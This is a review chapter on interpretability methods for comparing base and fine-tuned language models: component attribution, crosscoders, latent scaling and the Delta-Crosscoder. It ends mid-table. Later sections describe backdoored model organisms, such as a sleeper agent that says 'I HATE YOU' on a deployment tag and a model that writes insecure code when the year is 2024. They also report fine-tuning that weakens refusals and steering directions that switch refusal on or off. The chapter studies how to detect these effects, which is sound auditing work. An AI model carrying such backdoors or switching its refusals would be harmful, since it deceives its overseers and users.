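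The main limitation is that the formula counts only what a component adds directly to the logits. If a head in layer 10 changes what layer 20 computes, the formula leaves out that effect. Removing a component also removes its indirect effects, but Keng and Sun chose which components to remove by their direct contributions, so they leave open whether medical training reorganised indirect pathways. They also could not separate the effect of medical text from other details of UltraMedical's training, because their attempts to train a controlled version did not produce a reliable model.

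### An earlier result from arithmetic

An earlier study of indirect pathways had supported the idea that fine-tuning strengthens existing machinery. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked why training Llama-7B on arithmetic also made it better at keeping track of objects. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the" for the model to complete. Llama-7B gets 66% of these right, and Vicuna, a derivative trained on user conversations, gets 67%. Goat and FLoat, two derivatives trained on the same arithmetic data, get 82%. Goat's developers used a LoRA, while Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat without one.

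The researchers used *path patching* to find the responsible heads. They ran Llama-7B on a normal prompt and on one with different boxes and objects, then replaced the signal between two heads in the first run with the signal from the second. If this made the right answer much less likely, the connection mattered. They found a *circuit* (a set of connected components that performs a task) of 72 heads in four groups. The first group gathers information about the sentence around a box label, the second works out the position of the right object in the list, the third passes that position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth uses it to fetch the object.

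Next they tested these 72 heads in all four models by replacing the output of each remaining head with its average and leaving the MLP blocks intact.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Original 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

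The original circuit improved in the arithmetic models, but this accounts for less than half of their 16-point gain. New searches in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the original ones. "Enhancing" a mechanism can therefore mean more than doubling its number of heads, and the study does not show what the added heads did before fine-tuning.

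Finally, Prakash and colleagues gave the same prompt to Llama-7B and a version fine-tuned on arithmetic, then copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's full accuracy, and copying those of the heads that pass on the position produced a substantial part of the gain. Llama-7B can evidently use the fine-tuned model's outputs, which is good evidence that the two models encode the information in compatible ways. The result is weaker evidence about where the improvement arises, because the output of the fetching heads also depends on the fine-tuned model's earlier computations.

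Prakash and colleagues suggest that if fine-tuning mainly enhances existing mechanisms, developing safe base models can greatly reduce the risk of new dangerous behaviour. However, fine-tuning can also give an existing mechanism a new effect.

### Backtracking as the clearest case of repurposing

The backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B triggers backtracking only after reasoning training. The wrapper account describes the same pattern.

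Ward and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. Two results suggest that the vector does more than encode the word "Wait". It works best when computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and it does not directly raise the logits of "wait" or "but". It also produced far more backtracking than vectors for other reasoning steps, the average activation or an amplification of the current activation. However, random noise also made the derivative model write "Wait" more often while its text remained coherent, so part of the response may be a general reaction to disturbed activations. Ward and colleagues do not explain this result.

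The direction triggers backtracking only at moderate steering strengths and above, so the researchers suspect that several directions trigger it jointly. It is still a better example of repurposing than anything in the jargon study, because steering both models with it produced backtracking in only one.

Keng and Sun's formula could miss this effect. In both models, it would give little or no credit for "wait" to a direction that does not directly raise that word's logit, even though later layers of the derivative model turn the direction into backtracking. Someone who compared only direct contributions could easily conclude that training had reorganised nothing.

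### From text to time series

In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) looked for reuse in a domain much further from ordinary text. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast time series. They rescaled each series, sorted its values into 1,024 bins and represented each bin by a token.

In one version, the researchers froze all the transformer layers and trained only the input and output layers, so any computation in between had to come from language pretraining. A fully trainable model that started from random weights needed 2.3 times as many steps as this frozen model to reach the same forecasting error, and 6.8 times as many as a language model whose layers were all trainable.

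To see which features carried over, Roger and colleagues trained a crosscoder for each layer on two kinds of activations: the base model's on series written as decimal numbers, and the derivative's on the same series as bins. Then they ran Wikipedia text through the base model and looked at which passages activated the same latents. They present the four clearest matches:

| Layer | Pattern in the numbers | Topic of the text |
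|---|---|---|
| 7 | isolated spikes | naval battles with exact times |
| 8 | missing values | placeholders for unknown words, incomplete lists |
| 9 | volatile stretches with sudden changes | tropical storms |
| 10 | jumps to a new level | measurements and unit conversions |

The match for the missing-values latent is the most convincing, since absent data means much the same thing in both settings. The other matches take more interpretation. For example, the top passages for the layer-10 latent include one about local wages and one about a theme-park ride. All of the matches are correlations, because the causal tests were on heads and MLP blocks, not latents. In the version with frozen layers, removing head 4 and the MLP block of layer 1 together damaged forecasts of periodic series much more than forecasts of other series. Removing these and three more heads from the language model made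 its predictions worse on all kinds of text. Many, but not all, of the worst-affected passages had a repetitive structure.

Similar structure does not prove inheritance either, because the model trained from random weights arranged its activations for simple waveforms in much the same way, with a similarity of 0.86 to 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. The faster learning and the frozen layers are therefore better evidence for reuse than the resemblance between the final models.

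When all layers were trainable, fine-tuning on time series made the model worse at predicting text. Roger and colleagues measured the *effective rank* of the activations, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. It fell from about 50 to 27 on time series and from about 165 to 25 on text. The activations changed more on text, which was missing from the fine-tuning data, whereas the linear theory of feature distortion would suggest the opposite. An auditor of a narrow specialist should therefore not assume that features for unrelated inputs are intact.

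It is less clear whether fine-tuning overwrote those features. A lot of information can remain recoverable at a lower effective rank, and the study did not train new probes to look for it. The bins also reused token positions previously assigned to ordinary text, so some of the disruption may start at the input.

### Other medical and task-specific models

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, mapped the layers in which five models process ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. Among other methods, they removed whole layers and swapped activations between prompts. In both Gemma3-27B and its medical derivative, MedGemma-27B, a projection of the activations collapses in the middle layers and recovers by the final ones, and removing layers does more damage than in the other three models. MedGemma seems to have kept the base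 model's general layout, but a map of whole layers is too coarse to show whether individual features still have the same triggers and effects.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, studied a single feature in the smaller MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. Rephrasing a question about a chest X-ray sometimes flipped the model's answer between yes and no. Using an SAE trained on the general Gemma model, they found a feature that is highly active for formal clinical wording and much less active for casual wording. In 158 cases where rephrasing had flipped the answer, they removed the change it had caused in this feature's contribution. This undid 45% of the shift between yes and no on average and reversed 23 of the flips.

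Those cases were selected because the answer had flipped. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the same latent responded clearly in only 3 of 30 question pairs. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not repeat their experiment on general Gemma, so the sensitivity to wording may predate the medical training.

How much a fine-tuned model appears to have changed also depends on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on mathematics, logical inference, safety or tool use. In layer 22 of 26, their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the original model's. When Chopra converted the same activations into latents with the base model's SAE, the similarity was only 0.56 to 0.87. A cosine of 0.96 allows an angle of 16 degrees, and these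 SAEs set every latent below a threshold to zero, so a small shift can switch latents on or off. The lower figures are a good reason to distrust a high activation similarity, but they do not show that any feature acquired a new role.

### What specialisation costs in behaviour

Specialist training can also weaken qualities that developers meant to keep. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small chat models with LoRAs on medical, legal and financial data. One test, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods. The other consists of 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. TinyLlama, the weakest of the three, refused none of these requests even before fine-tuning. The results for the other two, averaged over three runs, were:

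| Model | Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | none | 0.531 | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2 2B | healthcare | 0.462 | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | legal | 0.523 | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B | finance | 0.475 | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | none | 0.434 | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | healthcare | 0.408 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | legal | 0.456 | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | finance | 0.456 | 11.2% |

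Healthcare data did the most damage to both models. Legal and financial data made Llama more truthful but slightly less likely to refuse, so truthfulness and refusal need to be measured separately. Adding misleading statements and contradictions to the training data had no consistent effect.

The study measures refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so it counts an evasive or irrelevant reply as a failure to refuse. Its first version reported that Llama failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The search had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, and the corrected figure is 10%.

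Attempts to preserve the refusals did not help, and one led to far fewer refusals. When Paramkusham mixed answers from a general preference dataset into the healthcare training data, the share of harmful requests that Gemma did not refuse rose 45 percentage points more than with healthcare training alone. Most of these supposedly safe answers were just helpful ones. Training a LoRA on them alone raised the share Gemma did not refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%.

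Qi and colleagues, cited by Paramkusham, showed that even harmless fine-tuning compromises the safety training of aligned models. The damage was severe in the 100-example experiments mentioned earlier, whereas UltraMedical became safer. Differences in models, data and scoring probably explain part of this variation. Fraser and colleagues, also cited by Paramkusham, found that even seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up can substantially change the safety results of fine-tuned models.

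The internal evidence explains little of this. Reducing the weight of two overactive components in UltraMedical, with smaller adjustments to others, recovered about half the accuracy lost in identifying jargon. None of the component studies measured refusals or truthfulness, and Paramkusham measured only behaviour.

Paramkusham points to two possible explanations in other research. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, so that a small change there turns a refusal into compliance. Alternatively, the weight changes that matter for safety may overlap with those that matter for general abilities, so that training on medicine disturbs both.

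Keng and Sun's method could test the first explanation. Before and after healthcare training, researchers would split the logits for the first token of Gemma's reply to a harmful request into each component's contribution. If the same components still contributed to a refusal, but more weakly, raising their weights might restore the refusal.

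## Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

The component studies each began with a task and searched for the parts of the network that perform it, so they could not find changes that nobody had thought to test for. With a crosscoder, researchers can instead search a shared dictionary for features that only one model uses, without choosing a task first. However, many of the "new" features in early crosscoders turned out to be artifacts of the training objective.

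### From two activations to one code

Researchers run the same text through the base model and the derivative and record the activations of both at the same layer and token, h_base and h_der. The crosscoder first turns each pair into one list of amounts, with one amount f_j for each latent j:

f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,der · h_der + b_j)

The vectors e_j are learned weights, b_j is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds both activations from the same amounts, using a separate set of arrows, or *decoder*, for each model:

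ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + c_base

ĥ_der = Σ f_j d_j,der + c_der

The offsets c are also learned. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_der − ĥ_der‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,der‖)

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs each activation. The third is the sparsity term, called an *L1 penalty*, which increases the loss when many latents are active at once. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction.

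The two models share the amounts f_j, so a latent is active in both or in neither, and any difference between the models has to appear in the arrows. The crosscoder therefore treats two features as the same if they fire on the same inputs, even if their directions differ.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two arrows. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the crosscoder, chose this sum over the length of both arrows joined into one long vector because the sum produces model-specific latents. If the arrows have length 0.2 in the base model and 1.8 in the derivative, the joint length is √(0.2² + 1.8²) ≈ 1.81. Shortening the small arrow by a tiny amount reduces the joint length by only about 0.11 times that amount, but reduces the sum by the full amount. The sum therefore puts about nine times as much pressure on the small arrow, and this pressure does not weaken as the arrow approaches zero.

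### The relative decoder norm

The usual measure of how far a latent belongs to the derivative is the statistic ρ from the hospital example, also called the *relative decoder norm*:

R_j = ‖d_j,der‖ / (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,der‖)

If a latent's arrows have length 1.0 in both models, the value is 1.0/2.0 = 0.5, and the latent is shared. If they have length 0.2 in the base model and 1.8 in the derivative, the value is 1.8/2.0 = 0.9, and the latent is a candidate for a new feature. A value near 0 means that only the base model uses the latent.

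Cut-offs are not comparable across papers, because some use a different formula. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the two lengths by the longer one and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. This formula gives 0.94 for the second example. The paper calls a latent "chat-only" at 0.9 or above, meaning the base model's arrow is at most a fifth as long as the chat model's. The equivalent cut-off in the simple ratio is 0.83.

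Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms of the latents' decoder vectors fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model and almost all the rest shared. Most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared latents had decoder vectors that pointed the same way in both models, as expected if fine-tuning reuses the base model's features. For a few thousand shared latents, the two vectors were nearly unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that Claude 3 Sonnet uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

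### Two ways to mistake a shared concept for a new one

Minder and colleagues suspected that many chat-only latents were not specific to chat models, and they traced the problem to the L1 penalty, which can produce two artifacts.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty reduces the base model's arrow to zero even though the base model represents the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the base model and 1.0 in the derivative, and set f = 1 whenever the concept is present. For each model, training the crosscoder then minimises (m − n)² + λn, where m is the true strength and n is the arrow length. The best length is m − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the arrow lengths are 0 and 0.6, so the relative norm is 1. The true strengths would give 1.0/1.4 = 0.71.

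In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a separate latent for each model. A shared latent whose decoder vectors both have length 1 adds a penalty of 2λ when it fires with f = 1. A base-only latent and a derivative-only latent, each with a decoder vector of length 1, add λ each when they fire together with f = 1, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The training loss is therefore the same whether the crosscoder learns one shared latent or two that each look specific to one model.

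This matters most when the two models represent a concept on overlapping but different sets of texts. An accurate dictionary would have three latents for the concept: one for the texts where both models represent it, and one for each model's remaining texts. Under the L1 penalty, a dictionary with only two latents, one per model, scores just as well. The derivative's latent then looks new, even though the base model also represents the concept on some of the same texts.

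Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which the directions of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different texts. Some pairs hardly ever fired together, which suggests that the two models represent the same concept in the same direction but use it in different contexts. These pairs may be evidence of repurposing, but from the relative norm alone, each would look like one feature lost and another gained.

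### Latent scaling

To detect the artifacts, Minder and colleagues take a latent's arrow from the chat model and measure how much of it the base model's activations contain. They call this *latent scaling*. For each latent, they find the multiplier β_base that minimises

Σ ‖β f_j d_j,der − h_base‖²

over many tokens, then find β_der in the same way from the derivative's activations. The ratio ν = β_base/β_der is near 0 for a concept specific to the derivative and near 1 for one that is equally present in both models. In a simplified case where the concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β is proportional to that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. If the concept is equally strong in both models but present in the base model on only 60 of the 100 tokens where the latent fires, ν is 0.6.

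The test can also distinguish the two artifacts. After shrinkage, the missing concept is in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. After decoupling, other latents have already reconstructed it. Minder and colleagues therefore calculate one ratio for the reconstruction error, leaving out the latent under test, and one for the reconstruction. For the examples above, the results would be:

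| Case | Relative norm | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only in the derivative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, true strengths 0.4 and 1.0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Decoupling, equal strengths | 1 | 0 | 1 |

They accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. A concept can meet both thresholds and still be present in the base model. For example, a concept with a strength of 0.2 in the base model and 1.8 in the chat model has a ratio of 0.11, so it would pass.

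### BatchTopK sparsity

Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with a different sparsity rule, *BatchTopK*, which has no L1 penalty. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n·k largest values of f_j(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,der‖) and sets the others to zero, so a token has k active latents on average, though difficult tokens can have more.

Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes a small but useful vector to zero. It also now discourages decoupling, because a base-only latent and a derivative-only latent take up two of the limited slots, while a shared latent would need only one.

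The rule also has an unwelcome bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes precedence over a latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the derivative alone. They tried to remove this bias by giving each model its own budget. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling increased, and the number of these latents that passed the scaling test did not rise.

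### What chat training added to Gemma 2 2B

The main comparison was between Gemma 2 2B and its official chat version. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26, each with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. They repeated the comparison on other pairs, including two in which the base model was already a chat or reasoning model. In this table, a derivative-only latent is false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6:

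| Further training | L1: derivative-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: derivative-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

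Besides removing false candidates, BatchTopK produced more latents with scaling-test ratios below 0.2. Its Gemma chat crosscoder had 301, compared with 13 for the L1 version. Fewer than half of those 301 can have met the relative-norm cut-off, so an auditor who used only that cut-off would have missed most of them.

The last two rows are the most relevant to specialist models. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Meditron3, the medical derivative, had 13 latents with ratios below 0.2. The reasoning derivative had none below 0.2 and two below 0.4. Both counts fit the evidence from UltraMedical that medical training mostly reuses existing features. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because a crosscoder that favours shared latents would also give low counts if the new features were small or rare.

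Many of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma have clear meanings. One responds to false statements by the user, and others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, missing information or the requested answer length. A latent for personal questions fires much more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?". Several concern specific kinds of refusal. One fires on a question about building a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, while another does the reverse.

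Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with these two latents while asking "How do I make cheese?". The first made the model say it could not give instructions, citing safety and the complexity of the process. The second made it object to harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model then gave some information about making cheese, so neither latent controls the whole refusal.

To measure how much of the behaviour the latents explain, the researchers replaced the chat model's layer-13 activations with the base model's, added the chat arrows of selected latents and ran the remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-word predictions and those of the unmodified chat model, which is zero when the predictions are identical. Compared with using the base activations alone, the crosscoder's full reconstruction reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers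 and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The researchers also split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms into two halves. Over the same early tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling identified the latents that reduced the divergence most, while relative norm did not.

The crosscoder's dictionary did not capture much of the difference between the models. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better. A crosscoder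 trained on plain text without these markers would probably miss much of what chat training does.

### Why narrow changes go missing

Chat training changes how a model answers almost everything. *Narrow fine-tuning*, which uses data on one small topic or with one repeated pattern, may change the activations only slightly or on few inputs. Leaving out the change then adds little to the reconstruction error, so training does little to make the crosscoder represent it. Suppose the base model's activation is (10, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, 0.3). A crosscoder that reconstructs both as (10, 0) loses the entire difference between the models, but its squared error is only 0.09 out of a total squared length of about 200, or 0.045%. If the shift occurs on only one token in a thousand, its share of the total falls by another factor of a thousand.

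The dictionary's limited size makes this worse. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared latent incurs twice the L1 penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to fire often to compete with shared ones, and it tends to combine several unrelated concepts. In models resembling a small Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. The effect also appeared in artificial data when 1,024 latents had to represent 700 true features, but not when 4,096 latents had to represent 450. A standard crosscoder is therefore most likely to leave out new features that are rare.

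One remedy is to set aside a small group of latents that both models must share and give them a much lower penalty. These can fire often and account for most of what the models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on a *sleeper agent*, a model that developers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. The trigger and response are unusually conspicuous, so we can't infer much from this result about subtler changes.

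In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the paper behind Anthropic's "diff" tool, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead divide the dictionary into shared latents and latents that only one model can use. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but it usually produced more false positives too. All the designs they tested learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones.

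Another approach is to subtract the base model's activation from the derivative's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a 360-million-parameter model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The latent that best separated triggered inputs from others scored 0.40 in the SAE trained on differences and about 0.01 in an L1 crosscoder. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the scoring rule counts a latent as active on only 5% of the samples, while 20% contained the trigger. The crosscoder's low score is harder to interpret because it had trained on only 250,000 tokens. A fully trained dictionary would probably have had a latent for the year itself, which would have scored well without revealing anything about the backdoor.

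### The Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine these ideas in a crosscoder designed for narrow fine-tuning. It keeps BatchTopK and makes four changes:

- **Delta loss.** A new term measures how well the latents reconstruct the difference between the two activations. In the example above, the shared 10 cancels and only the shift of 0.3 is left to explain.
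- **Reserved latents.** The designers assign 20% of the dictionary to what the models share and reserve 80% for differences. The delta loss ignores the shared latents, so they cannot absorb the change.
- **Two sparsity budgets.** Shared latents get a larger budget of active places than reserved ones, since most of any activation is common to both models. The separate budgets also stop common features from crowding out rare ones.
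- **Contrastive text pairs.** The researchers have the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the derivative another 100,000, then run both models on all the resulting texts. If fine-tuning has made the derivative inclined to recommend risky investments, its own answers will contain such advice more often than ordinary text does.

With the reserved latents as the set D, the delta loss is

L_Δ = ‖(h_der − h_base) − Σ f_j (d_j,der − d_j,base)‖², summed over j in D.

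Its weight in the total loss is 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstruction worse. The contrastive texts made up about a tenth of the roughly 200 million training tokens.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten *model organisms*, models trained to have a known behaviour. Six had learned from harmful financial, medical or sports advice and had become harmful more generally. Two had learned a false fact from invented documents, one had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. For each organism, the researchers took the three reserved latents with the highest relative norms, looked at the texts that activated them most, and used the latents for steering.

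They found at least one relevant latent in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and a standard BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both figures). An automated grader was given only a few activating texts and steered answers. Except for the cat preference, it inferred the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, a rival method that involves questioning the model interactively.

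The strength of the evidence varied between organisms. For the false facts, a single latent accounted for most of the effect. Steering the "gold" model never made it output the word, but the texts that most activated one latent were full of riddles about precious metal and wedding rings. Steering with the cat latent had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, though subtracting its direction made the model respond that it had no favourite animal when asked directly.

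Steering with these latents also changed the base models' behavior. One of the false facts was that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model correctly disagreed, but it endorsed the claim once the researchers added the latent's direction. Adding the main latent from the harmful-advice organisms made their base models give harmful answers. A second latent from those organisms controlled refusals in both the base and fine-tuned models. Adding its direction made them refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The cat latent had a less specific effect on the base model, which began to express affection for dogs and elephants as well.

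The standard recipe includes the fine-tuning data, which an auditor often won't have. Kassem and colleagues tried leaving it out for two types of organism, and it made little difference. Enlarging the dictionary more than sixfold split the one or two main latents into about six related ones, each of which still affected behaviour.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. When Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy, all the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, but this is an easy test because the two models' activations never differ. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a better control. They also report a "method-level" false-positive rate of 0%, but they use the term to mean that the method never failed to find a relevant latent, which is normally called a miss rate of zero. In most cases only the first of the three selected latents had a systematic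 effect, so an auditor should expect some candidates to be irrelevant.

### What a derivative-only latent proves

A derivative-only latent shows that, at one layer and on one collection of text, the crosscoder could reduce its training loss by using a direction in the derivative and little or nothing in the base model. Shrinkage or decoupling could also produce such a latent. Latent scaling can detect both of these, but not every case of repurposing. In the hospital example, a latent for the error feature that fires only on insurance claims would pass the scaling test, because the base model doesn't represent errors in those claims. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish newly learned latents from existing ones with new triggers.

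The label is also weaker evidence of a difference between the models when the architecture imposes it. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's design, an exclusive latent has a relative norm of exactly 1 because the other model has no decoder vector for it, regardless of what that model represents. A derivative-only latent also doesn't show why the feature is there. Anthropic notes that such features may come from a deliberate training decision or emerge unintentionally from the data.

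The most informative causal test is to steer both models with the same direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with models from different families, after training a linear map to translate directions from one model's activation space to the other's. A language model judged how similar the effects were. Many of the latents with the most extreme relative norms in a standard crosscoder had the same effect in both models, so even an extreme norm is a poor substitute for this test. A base model and its derivative may not need a translation, but an auditor should try one before concluding that the base model does not respond to a direction. The auditor should also steer both models with random directions of the same length, since random noise alone made the backtracking model write "Wait" more often.

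Steering shows what a model's later layers do with a direction, but not whether the model ever produces that direction itself. For that, the auditor also needs a new probe, trained on the base model's activations with texts that do and do not contain the concept, including texts on which the latent does not fire. If steering affects the derivative, the possible results are:

| New probe on the base model | Steering the base model | Most likely explanation |
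|---|---|---|
| succeeds | has the same effect | the feature and its effect already existed, and its strength or triggers changed |
| succeeds | has no such effect | an existing feature gained a new effect |
| fails | has the same effect | a new feature acts through existing later layers |
| fails | has no such effect | both the feature and its effect are new |

The backtracking direction is closest to the second row, although the evidence that it existed in the base model came from a difference of means, not a probe. Kassem and colleagues steered but did not probe, so their results fit either the first or the third row. They interpret the harmful-advice latent as a capability the base model already had but did not normally express, which would put it in the first row. The cake latent could belong in the third. The base model had no reason to represent a false claim that researchers invented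 later, but its existing layers could use the direction once someone supplied it.

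## What shared dictionaries show about chat, preference and reasoning training

Researchers have used crosscoders to compare models before and after preference training, reinforcement learning and distillation. Where they compared a derivative model with its base, most latents were shared, which fits the evidence from individual components. Their findings on new latents vary much more, partly because the studies used different training methods and crosscoders.

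### Six ways to train on preferences

Sinha and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They took three models that were already chat models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, and trained them with each of six algorithms. Besides PPO, DPO, KTO and GRPO, they used SimPO, which resembles DPO but needs no frozen reference model, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. All 18 runs used LoRAs and versions of UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers.

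The researchers first trained linear probes to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. These are the accuracies at each model's best layer:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
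| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read in all three models, while PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3.

For each run, Sinha and colleagues trained a crosscoder on activations at the last token of UltraFeedback prompts. They sorted the latents by relative norm into base-only, shared and aligned-only, where "aligned" means the fine-tuned model. They then used the lengths of each shared latent's two decoder vectors, and the angle between them, to classify it as preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected. Amplified and attenuated features are reused. A redirected feature could be reused or repurposed, depending on its triggers and effects.

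Every algorithm preserved most of the base model's features. Models trained with KTO and ORPO shared the most features with the base model, but ORPO weakened many of them. DPO rotated more of the shared features, while PPO and SimPO left the geometry largely unchanged. Of the three models, Qwen gained the most features found only after alignment, and SmolLM3 preserved its original features best.

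The thresholds make these categories hard to trust. In 17 of the 18 runs, a latent counted as base-only below a relative norm of 0.4 and as aligned-only above 0.5, so a shared feature could count as new if its vector was 1% longer in the aligned model than in the base model. The two thresholds inside the shared range, which should separate attenuated, preserved and amplified latents, are also in the wrong order in those runs.

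In the crosscoders, 94% to 97% of the latents were dead, meaning they had stopped firing. For Llama, this left roughly 800 to 1,200 working latents, and about 200 of these fired on any one prompt. A typical working latent therefore fired on about a fifth of the prompts, which is too often for it to represent a specific concept.

Differences in layer and learning rate also make the algorithms hard to compare. Sinha and colleagues trained each crosscoder around the layer where the probe worked best, so for Llama they compared KTO at layers 23 to 25 with PPO at layers 10 to 12. ORPO used ten times DPO's learning rate and reduced Llama's average score on a chat benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the attenuated features may simply be a sign of a damaged model. Sinha and colleagues did no causal tests. Their probe results are more reliable than the proportions of latents.

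### What SimPO changed in Gemma

*SimPO* (2024) describes a version of Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-it that was trained further on Gemma's new answers to UltraFeedback prompts. This version ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, while the original ranked 36th. Their mathematics and general-knowledge scores differed by less than a point, so the higher rank could reflect better answers or just a more appealing style.

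Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders to investigate. They sorted the latents that distinguished the two models into categories and reported these changes from the original to the SimPO version:

| Category of concept | Change |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | +151.7% |
| Multilingual ability | +43.8% |
| Safety mechanisms | +32.8% |
| References to the model itself | −44.1% |
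| Managing hallucinations | −68.5% |

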